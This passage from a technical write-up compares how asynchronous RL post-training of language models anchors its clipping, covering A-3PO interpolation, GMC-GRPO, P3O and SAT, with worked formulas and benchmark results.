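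If the anchor lags too far behind, the ratio $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ moves away from 1, and the filter for engine errors drops the tokens. With a decay rate of 0.9, the anchor is nine updates old on average, which is much older than the text. In the runs at 0.9, the share of tokens that still contributed to the update eventually fell almost to zero, and changing the thresholds didn't help. Even at 0.75, the share fell below 2% late in training.

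Resetting the average to the current weights whenever the share of contributing tokens fell below 90% prevented the late collapse. Only three resets occurred in the run. At a decay rate of 0.5, far more tokens kept contributing without a reset, but the model learned more slowly at first.

An engine fault could also trigger these resets. If the engine started returning bad probabilities, the filter would drop many tokens and the program would keep resetting an anchor that was fine. Frequent resets are therefore a reason to check the engine.

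### Using the engine's probabilities as the anchor

Of the options, verl's bypass mode takes the least compute, because it skips the trainer's pass and clips around the logged probabilities. It works even when several policy versions generated parts of the same answer, because each token has its own logged probability.

If the behavior policy also serves as the proximal policy, staleness and engine discrepancy both use up part of the clipping band before the trainer takes a step. AReaL's comparison with standard PPO gives a rough idea of the loss from stale text, which was almost nothing at a staleness of one training step and several points on AIME at eight.

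With a quantized engine, the discrepancy alone may be enough to make training fail. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with fresh FP8 rollouts and one gradient step per batch. Their GRPO baseline clipped around the engine's probabilities, with a wide band of 0.6 to 1.4. Training reward peaked at 0.542 at step 16 and fell below 0.1 by step 27. At step 30, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 0.2%, down from 7.7% before training. This was a single run, and the learning rate was still rising when it failed, so the band may not be the only cause.

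With one gradient step per batch, bypass mode doesn't save much compute. The trainer must compute $\pi_\theta$ for the gradient, and a stored copy of those probabilities is the batch anchor. An implementation that handles this case can therefore skip the separate pass and still compute the behavior weight, though the clip will have no effect.

### What interpolation changes

A-3PO also avoids the extra pass, but tries to keep a more recent anchor than the engine's. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, reason that the anchor only has to lie somewhere between the behavior policy and the current one, so a formula can supply it:

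$$\log\pi_{\text{prox}} = \frac{1}{d}\log\mu + \left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)\log\pi_\theta.$$

Here $d$ is the token's staleness in training steps. If $d$ is 0 or 1, the anchor is the behavior policy, as in bypass mode. As $d$ grows, the anchor moves toward the current policy.

Substituting this anchor into the clipped ratio gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}} = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\right)^{1/d}.$$

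At a staleness of 4, a clip at 1.2 on this ratio is therefore a clip at $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$ on the total ratio. The lower bound becomes $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. At a staleness of 8, the band runs from 0.17 to 4.30. Interpolation therefore amounts to clipping the total ratio with wider bounds for older text. (This assumes that the program treats the interpolated anchor as a constant. Otherwise, clipped tokens would still get a gradient through the behavior weight.)

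*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* proves the same point for interpolation in general, including when a program also filters on the behavior weight. A run that applied the equivalent bounds without interpolation had almost the same training curve.

The difference from a real anchor shows up in tokens that have moved by different amounts. Suppose the engine gave several tokens a probability of 0.20 four training steps ago, and all have positive advantages. The clip stops raising each token at these probabilities:

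| Probability at the start of the batch | Batch anchor | A-3PO | Engine's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

With the batch anchor, every token's probability can rise by up to 20% from its current value. With A-3PO, the first token's probability can more than double in a single batch, while the third's can hardly rise. This is because A-3PO's bound depends on the age of the text and not on how far the policy has already moved.

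The paper also proves that the variance of the clipped ratio goes to zero as staleness increases, and presents this as a stability result. But the clip never limits a ratio that is always close to 1. The variance moves to another part of the update, the behavior weight $(\pi_\theta/\mu)^{1-1/d}$, which the published objective doesn't cap. The smaller number of clipped tokens in the experiments follows from the same formula, so it isn't independent evidence of stability.

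The measured savings are real but modest:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: hours, final reward | Qwen3-8B: hours, final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 2.36, 0.793 | 26.15, 0.443 |
| Asynchronous, batch anchor | 1.82, 0.797 | 16.10, 0.627 |
| Asynchronous, A-3PO | 1.53, 0.791 | 14.54, 0.623 |

The 1.8-fold speedup in A-3PO's abstract is relative to synchronous training, so most of it comes from asynchronous generation. Compared with recomputing the proximal policy, A-3PO is 1.2 times as fast on the smaller model and 1.1 times as fast on the larger. The synchronous 8-billion-parameter run is also a strange baseline. Its final reward was 0.443, against 0.627 with asynchronous training, even though fresh data should be the easier case and AReaL's asynchronous runs at best roughly matched its synchronous ones. This gap suggests that something else went wrong in the synchronous run.

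At much greater staleness, A-3PO can fail. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system in which longer answers arrive later, with average delays of about 140 to 160 updates, and compared A-3PO with the paper's own method, GMC-GRPO, on six mathematics benchmarks. A-3PO's average sampled accuracy was higher on Qwen3-1.7B (45.3% against 41.5%) and slightly lower on Qwen3-4B (54.7% against 56.2%). On Qwen3-8B, A-3PO learned faster at first, but its training reward collapsed to nearly zero around step 430, while GMC-GRPO finished at 59.6% accuracy.

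By the formula, a clip at 1.2 corresponds to a total ratio of about $10^{11}$ at a staleness of 140. The clip therefore has almost no effect, and nothing else limits the weights, which could explain the collapse. He et al. give a similar explanation. Their test is far outside the range where anyone would normally recommend A-3PO, and the collapse occurred in a single run, but it does show that the method needs a maximum staleness or a cap on the behavior weight.

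### Objectives without a separate anchor

GMC-GRPO has no proximal policy. It computes the total ratio for each whole answer and averages the ratios over all answers to the same prompt. If the average exceeds a limit, 1.28 in the experiments, the method scales down the weight of every answer by the same factor. For ratios of 0.5, 0.7, 1.2 and 4.0, the average is 1.6, so the method multiplies all four by 0.8. This preserves the answers' relative weights, whereas capping each ratio at 1.28 would change only the last one.

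With a fixed delay of 128 updates, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.0% on MATH 500 using this method, 55.4% using a method that dropped each answer with a ratio above 1.28, and 35.3% using ordinary GRPO. With no delay, all three scored about 63%. Limiting the importance weights can therefore handle a lot of staleness without a recent anchor. The paper's theory predicts that larger groups reduce the remaining bias, but only while the ratios stay fairly close to 1, which is hard to guarantee for long answers.

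Fakoor and colleagues make a more direct case against a separate anchor. It brings several settings that someone has to fix before training: how to construct the anchor, how long to keep it, and where to cap the behavior weight. Their alternative, P3O, sets the strength of its limits from the current batch. Let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta/\mu$ be a token's total ratio and $e$ the effective sample size of these ratios over the batch. The loss is the average of

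$$-\min(\rho_t,\,e)\,\hat{A}_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + (1-e)\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{1}{\rho_t} - 1\right),$$

where the program treats $e$ and the weight in the first term as constants. If the policies match, $e$ is 1 and the gradient is that of ordinary GRPO on fresh data. For four tokens with ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 3.0, $e$ is about 0.67. The weights become 0.5, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67, and the second term gets a coefficient of 0.33.

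The second term estimates a KL penalty toward the behavior policy $\mu$, so $\mu$ is P3O's anchor in the broader sense. The penalty gets stronger as the ratios become more uneven. AReaL's objection to old anchors applies to P3O too. The estimate also shares the K3 penalty's weakness. For a token with $\rho_t = 0.01$ and $e = 0.9$, the penalty pushes the probability up about ten times as hard as an advantage of +1 would at a ratio of 1.

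In the FP8 test described above, P3O avoided the collapse and reached 17.3% on AIME 2024 at step 30. In asynchronous training on grade-school mathematics, using text generated by policies up to 10 versions old, P3O's training reward was lower than decoupled GRPO's for most of the middle of the run but higher at the end (0.607 against 0.510).

That run took one gradient step per batch, so the baseline's clip had no effect. The run therefore compared two ways of limiting importance weights. P3O caps them at 1 or lower and adds a penalty, while the baseline uses a fixed cap of 5. In a second run with two steps per batch, where the anchor did matter, P3O ended at 0.697 and GRPO at 0.618. These single runs on one easy dataset show that P3O can compete with a method that uses a separate anchor, but they are not enough to show that the anchor is unnecessary.

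Fakoor and colleagues also tried adding a proximal policy to P3O, so that the penalty pulled the policy toward a mixture of $\mu$ and a recent snapshot. The reward reached 0.673 and then fell to 0.012 by step 24, for reasons they didn't identify. The run sampled text at a temperature of 1.2, but neither the logged probabilities nor the trainer's accounted for this. All its ratios were therefore wrong, which makes the run weak evidence against using two anchors.

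### Bounds that adapt to staleness

Another approach is to keep the clip around the behavior policy but give different tokens different bounds. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, argue that the number of policy versions between generation and training is a poor measure of how stale a token is. Most tokens in an old answer still have nearly the same probability, but updates, numerical differences or expert routing have greatly changed the probabilities of a few.

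Their method, SAT, finds the 90th percentile $q$ of the absolute log ratio $|\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)|$ in each batch. Tokens below it keep the usual bounds. For a token above it, the method multiplies $\varepsilon$ by

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)/q\right)^2},$$

but only on the side toward which the ratio has moved. Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and a token's log ratio is 0.10, so its total ratio is 1.105. The factor is 0.2, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the upper bound falls from 1.2 to 1.04. If the advantage is positive, the token no longer contributes. If it is negative, the push back toward the behavior policy remains.

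SAT does the opposite of A-3PO, which loosens the bounds as text gets older. A-3PO is designed to avoid wasting old data, while SAT is based on the assumption that the most mismatched tokens are the least reliable. Each approach suits some tokens, because a mismatch can come from learning or from engine errors, and the total ratio doesn't separate the two.

The relative threshold can also remove the gradient from tokens with harmless mismatch when a batch is clean. If $q$ is only 0.001, a token with a ratio of 1.01 exceeds the upper bound of about 1.002 and loses its gradient. A minimum value for $q$ would prevent this.

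Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mostly with GSPO, a GRPO variant that clips the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. When they also used router replay, the best AIME 2024 scores were 35.8 with the engine one step behind and 34.8 with it eight steps behind. One baseline run at a lag of eight peaked at about 34, then fell to about 14 by step 449. The method therefore barely improves the peak score, and its main benefit, if it holds up, is preventing the later decline.

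### Which anchor large models use

Published descriptions of large models show no single standard. MiniMax-M1 used an objective called CISPO, which, as Fakoor and colleagues describe it, caps the importance weight at a fixed limit and never removes a token's gradient. CISPO has no separate proximal policy. DeepSeek-V3.2's rule for discarding answers, which uses the inference framework's probabilities, is closer to bypass mode.

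Other developers limit engine discrepancy and staleness separately. According to *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, this strategy has worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, ERNIE 5.0 and a trillion-parameter model from the Ling team. However, the formula for such a loss doesn't show which policy is the anchor, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ could come from the generating weights or from newer ones. The same paper reports that the training libraries verl, ROLL and SLIME do not solve the problem of missing probabilities. A team that uses one of them asynchronously may therefore be filtering for engine errors with a ratio that also includes staleness.

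The choice of proximal policy matters less when the age of the data is limited. He et al. list GLM-5 and AReaL among systems that use timeouts or a maximum delay. In AReaL's own test, the batch anchor and standard PPO differed by only 0.3 points on AIME when maximum staleness was one training step.
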